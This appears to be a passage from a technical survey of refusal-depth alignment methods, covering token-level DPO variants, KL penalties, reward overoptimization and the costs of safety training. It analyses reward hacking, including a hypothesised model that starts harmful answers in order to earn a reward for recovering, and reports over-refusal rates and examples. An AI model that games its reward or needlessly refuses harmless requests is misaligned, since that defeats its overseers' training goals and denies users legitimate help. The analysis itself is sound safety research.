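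In safety training the rejected answer is harmful, so its token positions are where a model would need to recover. Suppose that at one such position the reference model assigns 99% probability to the next harmful token and 1% to a refusal, and training changes these to 10% and 90%. At $\beta=0.1$, the drop in the harmful token's probability adds 0.23 to the value inside $\sigma$, so plain DPO rewards the change. But the KL divergence at that position rises by 2.2, and TDPO2 subtracts 0.11. At $\alpha=1$ it would subtract 0.22, leaving almost no reward for switching to a refusal.

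This happens because, when the reference model is nearly certain of the harmful token, the average that TDPO subtracts comes mostly from that token. In theory, TDPO therefore weakens DPO's push away from a harmful answer where a shallowly aligned model is most likely to continue it. The same term also raises the weight on pairs whose rejected answer has drifted most, so training on them continues longer. Only testing the model after harmful prefixes could show which effect is larger, and Zeng and colleagues didn't do this.

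The TDPO experiments used small models, GPT-2 Large for film reviews and Pythia-2.8B for dialogue. On Anthropic's dialogue data, TDPO2 scored 67.3% on the paper's measure of agreement with human preferences, compared with 59.4% for DPO. Its answers were also more varied, with an entropy of 4.9 compared with 3.2. *TGDPO* (2025) later compared TDPO with DPO on three general benchmarks and found very similar results.

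*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that DPO wastes KL divergence by changing predictions for tokens that don't affect the reward, and that token weights can redirect the change to those that do. The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective has no such waste, so any waste comes from stopping training short of that solution. Even perfect weights couldn't teach a model to return to refusing after a harmful opening unless the training data included examples of such recovery.

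### Penalizing tokens that become more likely

Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, look for trouble in individual tokens of the rejected answer. They score each token by how much its probability has changed:

$$s_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}$$

A non-negative function, such as $\max(s_t,0)$ or the smoother $\log(1+e^{s_t})$, turns $s_t$ into a risk score. The method selects tokens whose risk is well above the answer's median and adds their average risk to the DPO loss. The penalty grows during training so the model first learns the general preference.

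TDPO resists any change along the rejected answer, whereas TLRS-DPO pushes down tokens that have become more likely and lets the others become less likely. TLRS-DPO would therefore obstruct recovery less, but it doesn't raise the probability of a refusal either.

The risk score is a poor proxy for harm because it measures how much a token's probability has changed from the reference model. Suppose an aligned model gives the next token of a poison recipe a probability of 95% both before and after training. The token's score $s_t$ is zero, even though continuing the recipe is the behaviour that makes refusal shallow. A harmless word whose probability rose from 1% to 5% would have a much higher score.

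The selection rule can also fail. DPO usually lowers the probability of rejected answers, so more than half of their tokens may have become less likely. With $\max(s_t,0)$, the median risk and the typical distance from it are then both zero, so the threshold is zero and every token passes. Tokens with zero risk add nothing to the penalty but still count in the average, which weakens the penalty on the few tokens that became more likely. The smoother function avoids this problem.

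Ji and Wan trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B chat models. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated 86.8% of answers safe after training with TLRS-DPO, 80.5% to 83.6% after three other token-level methods, and 76.2% after DPO. These results show safer answers to ordinary prompts, but the experiments included no harmful prefixes, so they did not test the depth of refusal.

A further experiment removed parts of the method and measured accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safer and less safe answers. Accuracy was 64.8% for plain DPO, 66.5% for the method without token scoring and 73.1% for the full method. Without token scoring, the published loss is the same as plain DPO, so the first two figures should agree. The 1.7-point difference may be ordinary variation between runs, in which case smaller differences in the same comparison are weak evidence. The 8.3-point difference between plain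 DPO and the full method is less likely to be due to such variation.

### DPO on ordinary harmful requests

DPO can teach models to refuse ordinary harmful requests very effectively, even to excess. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) used SFT to teach eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to follow instructions, then applied DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF and compared the results with their own method, Suan. The table shows averages over the eight models.

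| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After Suan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, HarmBench | 39.6% | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| ASR, AdvBench | 42.6% | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 4.2% | 25.3% | 7.4% |
| Over-refusal, OR-Bench | 1.9% | 31.7% | 4.0% |
| Answer quality, AlpacaEval (1 to 5) | 4.31 | 3.93 | 4.37 |

DPO cut harmful answers by almost 90%, but it also made the models' answers less useful and led them to refuse a quarter or more of the harmless requests. Suan avoided most of these side effects but produced about twice as many harmful answers as DPO. The comparison somewhat favours Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings using three of the benchmarks in their main results and ran the other methods with default settings.

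They also tracked the likelihood of the preferred answers while training Gemma-2 and found that DPO greatly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar drop in the likelihood of refusals after harmful prefixes. In ordinary use, this drop needn't lead to harmful answers, since the model can refuse in words that don't appear in the training data.

Zhao and colleagues want training on refusals to continue for longer, while Cherednichenko and Klypa want less training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Both complaints arise because DPO weights each pair by how far the model's preference between the two responses has shifted from the reference model's. A pair that the reference model ranked correctly by a million to one therefore starts with the same weight, 0.5, as a pair it ranked wrongly.

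Suan therefore compares the current probabilities of the two answers directly and adds a separate term for staying near the reference:

$$L_{\text{Suan}}=-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+\tau\big)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\big(\tfrac12 s(y)\big)$$

Here $\tau=1$ is a margin, unrelated to the $\tau$ in W-DOOR, and $\beta=0.1$. The right-hand term pulls both answers toward their reference probabilities, with a force that never exceeds $\beta/2$, so it pushes the preferred answer up if that answer becomes less likely than under the reference. Suan works on whole answers, so it is not a token-level method.

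After a harmful prefix, the same term would work against recovery. In the earlier example, training had raised the refusal's probability from 0.1% to 1% and cut the harmful continuation's to 0.005%. Suan's preference term would push the refusal's log-probability up with a weight of only 0.002, because the refusal is already 200 times as likely as that one harmful wording. The term for staying near the reference would push it down with a weight of 0.04. Suan would therefore move the refusal back toward 0.1%, and the model would continue with some other harmful wording. Cherednichenko and Klypa tested Suan only on ordinary prompts and left its resistance to jailbreaks for future work.

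## Does loosening later tokens reopen reward hacking?

Loosening the KL penalty on later tokens probably makes reward hacking easier when reinforcement learning uses a learned reward, because the model has more room to exploit the reward's errors on those tokens. This conclusion rests on theory and on experiments with other tasks, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on refusals. Supervised recovery training mostly avoids the problem because it has no learned reward to exploit.

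### What the KL penalty does against overoptimization

Later work builds on the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgments are expensive, the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then trained a language model to maximize a proxy's score and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

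The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning fits

$$R(d)=d\,(a-c\log d)$$

where $a$ and $c$ depend on the reward model. The peak is at $d=e^{a/c-1}$. If $a$ were three times $c$, the gold score would peak at a divergence of about 55 nats and be back at its starting value by about 400. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores.

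In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty only made the model stop sooner on the same curve, much as ending the training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point in theory, calling KL regularization a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without repairing the reward.

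How far a model can safely move from its starting point depends on how much preference data the reward model has learned from. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, more divergence adds no gain and risks overoptimization. Ten times as much data therefore raises the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 nats. The formula closely fit the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. But these budgets don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because the experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL for a similar gain.

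The theory also has a factor $p$, roughly the share of the data that is relevant to a given request, which changes the budget to $\log(pM)$. This could leave too small a budget for recovery. If one comparison in 10,000 involved an answer with a harmful start, only 30 of the 300,000 would be relevant, and the budget would fall from 12.6 nats to 3.4, less than the 3.8 needed to raise recovery from 1% to 90% after a single prefix. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, whereas a reward model might learn from a few examples that stopping is better than continuing.

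### When a small divergence hides a large error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that even a tight KL limit gives no protection when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the reward model overvalues one in a million of the reference model's answers by 1,000 points, and one in a trillion by a million points. A trained model that writes the first kind 1% of the time gains 10 points of average reward at a KL divergence of 0.082 nats from the reference model. A model that writes the second kind once in 100,000 answers gains the same 10 points at a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If the reward errors have a heavy enough tail, the average reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks toward zero and the answers get no better on average.

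The proof shows that such models exist, not that training would find them. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty instead lets true quality grow without limit, provided it has no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the rewards from two open reward models. They also searched for token strings that one of them, Starling 7B, would score very highly. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, at a divergence of more than 13 nats. Both models were fairly small and dated from 2024 or earlier. Light tails in the reward also suggest, but do not prove, light tails in the error.

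A harm score between 0 and 1, like the one in Young's theory, rules out this kind of failure because no answer can gain more than one point. For such a score, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average to $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.02 nats can therefore raise the average score by at most 0.1. Above 2 nats, the limit exceeds the score's full range and gives no protection. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses a bounded reward in ordinary RLHF, the estimated probability that people would prefer an answer to a reference answer, and credits the bound for its stable training.

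Another option is to change the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers that have become many times more likely. The version of order 2 is

$$D_2(p\,\|\,q)=\log\sum_y \frac{p(y)^2}{q(y)}$$

In the example above, the divergence is about 4.6 nats for both strategies, so exploiting the rarer error no longer reduces the penalty. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards in better agreement than KL did. But the same property could hinder recovery at first, because raising the chance of recovery from 0.01% to 1% adds 0.036 nats of KL but 0.68 nats of this divergence.

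Other work replaces the KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that removing the penalty did serious damage with an ordinary reward model, but that the penalty was unnecessary with one that avoids overestimating unfamiliar answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalized large gradients instead and got better results in most cases, especially when the reward model was weak. A developer who wants to give later tokens more freedom could therefore combine the looser penalty with one of these safeguards.

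### What a looser penalty does to a single token

Take one position in an answer. Let $V(v)$ be the value of writing token $v$ next, meaning the expected reward of the finished answer minus the KL penalties still to come. The best next-token distribution $p$ maximizes

$$\sum_v p(v)V(v)-\beta_t\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta_t$ is the constraint strength at that position. The solution has the same form as the one for whole answers:

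$$p^*(v)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,e^{V(v)/\beta_t}}{Z_t}$$

where $Z_t$ is again the rescaling factor, and the earlier proof carries over.

Suppose the reward model scores one token one point too high and all the others correctly. The error multiplies that token's odds by $e^{1/\beta_t}$. For instance, the reference model might end 1% of its answers with a flattering remark that the reward model scores too high.

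| Constraint strength | Factor by which the odds rise | Answers with the flattering remark |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 99.6% |

The table takes its strengths from Qi and colleagues' constrained fine-tuning loss, which is supervised, and shows what they would do in reinforcement learning. The tight constraint on the first five tokens would not prevent a flattering remark at the end of an answer. In a 200-token answer, the other 195 tokens would be under the loosest setting, 0.1.

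The figures also depend on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving every $\beta_t$. Whether the later tokens are loosened at all depends on the penalty the developer used before. If its strength was already 0.1 everywhere, keeping 0.1 for the later tokens and tightening the early ones does not loosen the constraint on any token. Lowering the later strength from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise the factor from 22,000 to almost 500 million.

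A correct reward affects the model in the same way as a reward error of the same size. If the reference model recovers 1% of the time after a harmful prefix, and recovering correctly earns one more point, the best model recovers 1.6% of the time at a constraint strength of 2 and 99.6% at 0.1. A constraint weak enough to make recovery easy to learn therefore makes an equally large error just as easy to exploit.

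Keeping the looser penalty but ignoring later tokens in the reward wouldn't solve this, because the model would then get no reward for recovering. Once the score depends on later tokens, errors in scoring those tokens matter too.

A developer can limit the risk of reward hacking by loosening the penalty only after harmful prefixes that the training process supplies, so that ordinary answers keep the full penalty. The reward model could still score recoveries wrongly, but the language model would not learn to end harmless answers with flattery any more easily than before.

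### Hacking where the reward is decided

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Peek at the Answer* that hacking can concentrate on the few tokens that determine the reward. They studied mathematics training without an answer key. Each model writes several solutions to a problem, and a solution earns a reward if its final answer matches the majority. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed as the models began to give the same final answer to every problem in a batch, and even across batches. Making a popular answer more likely was an easier way to raise the reward than reasoning better.

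Their remedy computes the reward from the final answers but removes the answer tokens from the reward's gradient, so training acts on the reasoning and formatting. They also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to an answer's share of the votes. With both changes, training stayed stable. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 43.3 over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4 for majority voting at its best checkpoint and 43.9 for training with the correct answers.

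This supports the worry about later tokens, since final answers come at the end of a solution. But the remedy doesn't transfer easily to refusals. The refusal tokens themselves determine whether a model has recovered, so removing them from the gradient would also remove most of the training signal for recovery.

### Selective penalties in reasoning training

Weakening the KL penalty on selected tokens in reinforcement learning has worked well when the reward was accurate. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers step by step. The model first learned to add numbers of up to $N$ digits from worked examples, and was then trained on slightly longer ones with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise.

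Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model tended to treat a number as shorter than it was. The pretrained model was also less certain at these tokens than elsewhere. Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiplied the KL term at each position by

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the pretrained model's prediction and $H_{\max}$ its largest possible value. (They write the exponent as $\beta$.) If the model is certain, the weight is 1 and the full penalty applies. If the fraction is 0.87, an exponent of 10 reduces the weight to 0.25.

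In their test, a model pretrained on adding numbers of up to seven digits was trained further on eight-digit numbers. It did much better with the weighted penalty than with the ordinary one. With the ordinary penalty, it often fell back to its earlier predictions at the critical tokens. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the task and model are very simple. The experiment also couldn't reveal overoptimization of a flawed reward, because the reward measured exactly what was wanted, a correct sum.

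In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea on larger models. In each answer, they removed the KL penalty from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, which are often words that connect steps of reasoning, and applied a penalty of strength 0.001 to the rest. They also allowed each update to change the high-entropy tokens more than the others. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 67.1% with this method and 61.6% with a standard method that had no KL penalty.

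They also varied the penalty on the more certain tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 26.6% on a coding benchmark with no penalty, 29.4% with a penalty strength of 0.001, and 26.2% with a strength of 0.005. Without the penalty, the model's text became more repetitive and its training less stable. Repetition doesn't earn a reward for correct code, so this was probably a breakdown in training rather than reward hacking. Still, removing the penalty can do harm even when the reward is reliable.

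Two newer methods also choose tokens by their role. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies KL constraints to low-entropy tokens, with a strength that depends on how much each token contributes to the loss of variety in the model's answers. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps the penalty on tokens that are essential to the reasoning. Once an answer exceeds a length limit, it removes the penalty from redundant tokens and adds a term that makes them less likely. That term grows with the excess, reaching a fifth of its maximum strength at 1,250 tokens when the limit is 1,000.

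The success of these methods is weak evidence about learned rewards. A penalty of strength 0.001 would hardly restrain a model from exploiting a large error in a reward model, so the accuracy of the reward must be the main thing preventing reward hacking. The Wasserstein paper notes that some recent large-scale training runs with rule-based rewards used no KL penalty.

The rules for choosing tokens could also make it harder for the model to recover from a harmful prefix. They keep the penalty where the reference model's next-token entropy is low, and a shallowly aligned model may have very low entropy in the middle of a harmful recipe, where its behavior would need to change most. A developer would therefore have to identify harmful prefixes directly instead of relying on entropy.

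### Methods without a learned reward

The weakness of supervised recovery training is instead that the model can copy mistakes in its training data. The model learns to reproduce a fixed refusal after a fixed prefix, and no reward model scores answers it generates itself. Loosening the constraint on later tokens lets it copy the data more closely but doesn't encourage it to search for text that a reward model overvalues. The same is true of the weak constraint on later tokens in Qi and colleagues' loss, where the danger comes from harmful data.

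Reward hacking can return if a developer uses a reward model to select the training data. Suppose the developer samples 100 refusals to each request and trains on the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues give the KL divergence for choosing the best of $n$ answers as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 3.6 nats for 100. They also found overoptimization with this kind of selection, even though it changes none of the model's weights. A model trained on the selected answers would learn the reward model's errors along with its preferences.

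DPO has no separate reward model either, but it can overoptimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tried seven constraint strengths with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

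As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rates rose and then fell, and the formula from Gao and colleagues fit this curve well. With loose constraints, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. Larger models and models trained with IPO were less prone to this decline. Correcting for length didn't prevent it, so the models weren't merely learning to write longer summaries.

Training statistics were of little use in predicting overoptimization. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at ranking the preferred summary above the rejected one had almost no relation to the quality of the summaries it wrote. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the overoptimization to the training problem being under-constrained. Zhao and colleagues raised a similar objection in the context of refusals, that DPO doesn't directly control answers outside the training pairs.

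DPO with looser constraints on later tokens could therefore overoptimize even though it has no reward model. To detect this, a developer would have to judge the model's own answers throughout training instead of relying on the loss or ranking accuracy.

### How a model could game refusal training

If a safety score counts only harm, a model can score well by refusing everything. A refusal to explain photosynthesis scores as well as a good explanation, and only the KL penalty or a separate reward for usefulness favors the explanation. Safety training has been observed to cause excessive refusal, including in the DPO runs by Cherednichenko and Klypa, although those runs don't show that the models were exploiting a learned reward. Loosening the penalty on later tokens could produce a new form of excessive refusal, in which a model starts a harmless answer and then breaks off. This is an inference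 from the objective, and researchers have not reported it.

A model can also produce the signs of refusal without being safe. Qi and colleagues suspected that the standard apologetic opening was itself a kind of reward hacking. When Li and colleagues trained a model with a badly chosen list of safety tokens, it inserted empty paragraphs instead of refusing. Insertion attacks by Lyu and colleagues showed that models can return to a harmful answer after a refusal phrase. None of these cases involved a learned reward for recovery, but such a reward could encourage the same behaviour if it depended on particular words.

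Young's recovery penalty shows how this can happen, because it favours a recovery token such as "I" regardless of what follows. Suppose that midway through a harmful answer, the base model writes "I" 1% of the time, and that one in ten of the sentences it begins this way is a refusal, while the rest continue the answer, as in "I recommend using a larger container". A penalty of 5 raises the probability of "I" to 60%. If the model then continues as the base model would, it refuses only 6% of the time. Scoring the whole continuation would avoid this particular mistake.

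Third, a model could learn to start harmful answers to earn a reward for stopping. This is also an inference, and no published experiment seems to have observed it. Suppose a scoring rule gives one point for refusing immediately and two for starting harmfully and then recovering, and an aligned model starts harmfully 0.1% of the time and can always recover. With a constraint strength of 0.1 on the first token, the model would start harmfully 96% of the time at the optimum. The rate would be 0.7% at a strength of 0.5 and 0.2% at a strength of 2.

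A tight constraint on the first tokens therefore helps against this form of gaming, as long as the reference model already refuses there. But it's better to remove the incentive. An immediate refusal should score at least as high as a recovery, and the harmful prefix should come from a separate source, so that the model gets no reward for writing it. Recovery examples and Young's penalty already use prefixes from a separate source.

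### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to measure proxy reward, true quality and the depth of refusal in the same training runs. Studies of overoptimization measure a proxy and a gold score but don't use harmful prefixes. The main experiments on recovery use these prefixes but train with supervised losses, so they have no proxy reward to overoptimize.

Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one aligned model against the same reward model, some with a uniform KL penalty and others with a looser penalty on later tokens. The training data for every copy would include harmful prefixes. A stronger judge not used in training would score the answers to both harmful and harmless requests, and the researchers would measure recovery after prefixes of several lengths.

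Models should be compared at the same total KL divergence. Otherwise, a model with a looser penalty on later tokens might hack more because it moved further from the reference model, rather than because of where the penalty was loosened. Matching the totals would still leave some uncertainty because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a small change in the right place can alter behaviour a great deal. Reporting the divergence separately for early and late tokens, and for harmful and harmless requests, would therefore help.

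## What do these methods cost in capability and needless refusals?

Deeper refusal does not have to reduce capability much. Some models have learned to resist harmful prefixes while losing little on reasoning tests. The theoretical argument that the loss must be large relies on KL divergence, which is a poor guide to what a model can still do. Needless refusals increase more consistently, though their number depends heavily on the training data. No published test seems to measure how often models break off a harmless answer halfway through, which is the error most specific to deep refusal.

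### How the KL cost grows with depth

Young argues that deeper alignment requires more total KL divergence from the base model, and that it may therefore sacrifice some fluency or knowledge. The calculation uses the recovery penalty, whose strength $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each token. When $\mu$ is small, the KL at each position grows with the square of the penalty there. If the positions are otherwise alike, the total is proportional to

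$$\mu^2\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{2(t-1)}=\frac{\mu^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ the total is about 5 times the KL at the first token, and at $\gamma=0.99$ it is about 50 times. At $\gamma=1$ the penalty has full strength at every token, so the total grows with the answer's length, without limit. For a 500-token answer it would be 500 times the first-token KL.

This approximation understates the effect of a strong penalty. For a base model that recovers 1% of the time and a penalty of 5, it gives 0.12 nats at the first token, while Young's exact formula gives 2.1. Summed over a long answer, the exact values come to about 7 nats at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 60 at $\gamma=0.99$, so the total is still roughly ten times larger at the higher setting.

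These totals assume that the model encounters every position of a long harmful text, as it does when an attacker supplies one. An aligned model rarely reaches most of those positions by itself. Suppose it begins 0.1% of its answers to harmful requests harmfully, then has a 60% chance of recovering at each token. Each harmful stretch lasts fewer than two tokens on average, so the ability to recover adds only about 0.0035 nats to the average KL of its answers. On harmless requests, it could add nothing.

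### Why KL is a poor measure of lost ability

If a model could learn its response to each prefix separately, recovery would cost nothing on harmless tasks, because a mathematics problem never leads through the opening of a bomb recipe. But a transformer uses the same weights for both. Young's appendix gives a formula for the side effects of a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

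The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights. Young uses it to analyze later tokens of the same answer, but this analysis also works for harmless text if $F$ is computed on that text. The side effects are small when recovery training mainly changes weights that matter little for harmless answers. Mixing harmless examples into the training, as Qi and colleagues did, encourages such changes.

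Even on harmless text, a larger KL divergence doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss of ability. Suppose a model gives the correct last digit of a sum a probability of 99%, and training reduces this to 50%. This adds 1.6 nats of KL divergence and halves the model's accuracy. A new habit of opening with "Let's see" could easily add more without reducing its ability. In the experiment by Bach and colleagues, most capability scores changed by only a point or two at a KL divergence of 6 to 10.

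### How researchers count needless refusals

Tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which contains the word "kill" but asks how to stop a program. The usual test is XSTest. Others include OKTest, the test set of FalseReject, and the harmless part of WildJailbreak, which some researchers call WildBenign.

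The measured refusal rate also depends on how researchers count refusals. Some teams search answers for refusal phrases, while others use a second model to judge the answers. A phrase search can count a useful answer as a refusal because the answer contains "I cannot recommend", and it can miss an unusually worded refusal.

Two papers trace needless refusals to shortcuts that models learn from their training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that harmful training requests also contain harmless wording, and that models learn to refuse in response to that wording too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits each refusal into a refusal statement and the explanation that follows, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to needless refusals.

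Recovery training could create new triggers for needless refusals. Its examples teach a model to refuse partway through an answer, after certain kinds of text, so the model might learn to refuse after numbered steps or the names of chemicals, even in a school laboratory guide.

Models can also needlessly refuse requests that don't look dangerous. In *Beyond Safe Data*, a comparison model called SafeLM declined to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style because the style was "not appropriate", and declined to design an advertisement for diapers because it wouldn't help with children's products.

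### Protecting reasoning with a corrected gradient

The team behind *SAVeR²* tried to remove what researchers call the safety tax, the loss of reasoning ability that comes with safety training. Their method trains on safety, reasoning and harmless data together. At each update it computes one gradient for safety, $g_s$, and one for reasoning, $g_r$. The two conflict when their inner product, $g_s\cdot g_r$, is negative. In that case the method replaces the safety gradient with a version that has the conflicting part removed:

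$$g_s^{\text{new}}=g_s+\frac{|g_s\cdot g_r|}{g_r\cdot g_r}\;g_r$$

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, with a safety gradient of $(1,-1)$ and a reasoning gradient of $(0,1)$. Their inner product is $-1$, so the corrected safety gradient is $(1,0)$, which still changes the first weight but no longer opposes the reasoning gradient on the second.

The team proves that, for small enough steps, the corrected safety update doesn't reduce reasoning performance. But to keep more of the safety gradient, the method computes $g_r$ only from the reasoning problems that conflict least with safety. The guarantee therefore covers only average performance on those problems and excludes the ones where safety training is most likely to reduce performance.

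The team tested three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The average score over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for the 14-billion-parameter model. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, the MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

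Some losses don't show in the averages. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 66 before training, 56 after training with the gradient correction, and 54 after training without it. The correction helped more on MATH-500, where the model scored 92.8% before training, 93.1% after training with the correction, and 90.6% after training without it.

Joint training on mathematics and code may also have raised the scores and hidden some of the capability loss from safety training. The theory compares each safety update with an update on reasoning alone, but the main results compare the finished model with the original. A copy of the original trained only on reasoning would be a better control.

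Needless refusals increased far more than you would expect from the capability scores. The next table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with and without training on harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Test | Original model | SAVeR² without harmless data | SAVeR² with harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals, XSTest | 3% | 42% | 10% |
| Needless refusals, OKTest | 3% | 36% | 18% |
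| Needless refusals, FalseReject | 8% | 65% | 39% |
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 51.7% | 99.0% | 96.1% |

Adding harmless training data halved the average rate of needless refusals and reduced safety by only three points. But the model still refused 39% of the requests from FalseReject, although that data came from the same collection. The safety scores in the paper's main results match those of the version without harmless data, so the model's reported capability scores probably come from that version too.

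The method's low average KL divergence on general prompts doesn't rule out large changes on harmless requests that look dangerous, which is where these refusals occurred. The low divergence is still consistent with the idea that deep changes can leave ordinary tasks unaffected.

### Letting a model learn from its own answers

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the safety tax to supervised training on fixed answers, which makes a model copy every word of an example, including wording unrelated to safety. The paper's method, OPSA, instead has the model write its own answers and corrects the model's predictions at each token.

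The corrections come from a teacher, a frozen copy of the same model with an extra instruction. For a harmful request, the instruction permits only a refusal. For a harmless one, it forbids refusing. The student sees just the request. If $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's distributions over the next token, training reduces

$$\sum_t\tfrac12\Big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)+D_{\text{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)\Big]$$

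along the student's answer. Where the two already agree, the gradient is close to zero, so training should leave most harmless text alone.

To see where the corrections fall, Fu and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B answer 500 harmful requests and compared its predictions with the teacher's. The divergence peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after about the thirtieth. It was also high for particular tokens, mainly words that begin compliance, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and formatting such as "Title" and asterisks. Most of the divergence for these tokens remained after the team subtracted the average divergence at the positions where each token occurred, so their early position didn't explain it.

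The model trained with OPSA ended up closer to the teacher than one trained with ThinkSafe, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on refusals it wrote under instruction. ThinkSafe corrected several of the opening words but left a high divergence on formatting tokens. Fu and colleagues conclude that OPSA concentrates its changes on the decision to comply. But they measured how far each trained model still was from the teacher, not how far it had moved from its starting point. Testing their explanation of the safety tax would require measuring that movement on harmless text.

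They trained five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They also compared OPSA with SafeChain, which trains on answers from a larger model. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Measure | Original models | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, three tests | 54.1% | 41.3% | 17.2% | 12.5% |
| Needless refusals, two tests | 0.7% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
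| Reasoning, five tests | 68.3 | 63.8 | 64.8 | 67.9 |
| MATH-500 alone | 87.6 | 81.7 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) alone | 67.1 | 66.6 | 61.8 | 70.5 |

OPSA lowered the overall reasoning score by only 0.4 points, compared with 3.5 for ThinkSafe and 4.5 for SafeChain. However, it lowered every model's MATH-500 score, by 11.6 points for the smallest model, and gains in coding offset much of this loss in the overall score. OPSA raised Qwen3-8B's HumanEval score from 82.9% to 93.3%, and SafeChain raised it almost as much. Safety training is unlikely to have made the model better at programming, so the gain may come from a change in how it formats or ends its answers.

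OPSA also cut the average success rate of harmful-prefix attacks from 36.3% to 1.3%, compared with 6.4% for ThinkSafe. The original models gave harmful answers to between 27% and 73% of harmful requests, so early in training they wrote many harmful openings themselves. A model that already refuses would write far fewer of these openings for the teacher to correct. The teacher's corrections also fade after about thirty tokens, so the resistance may not extend to long prefixes.

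The comparison with ThinkSafe doesn't isolate the effect of training a model on its own answers. The model generated ThinkSafe's harmless examples without any special instruction, while the OPSA teacher was instructed never to refuse harmless requests. That could account for some of the difference in needless refusals.

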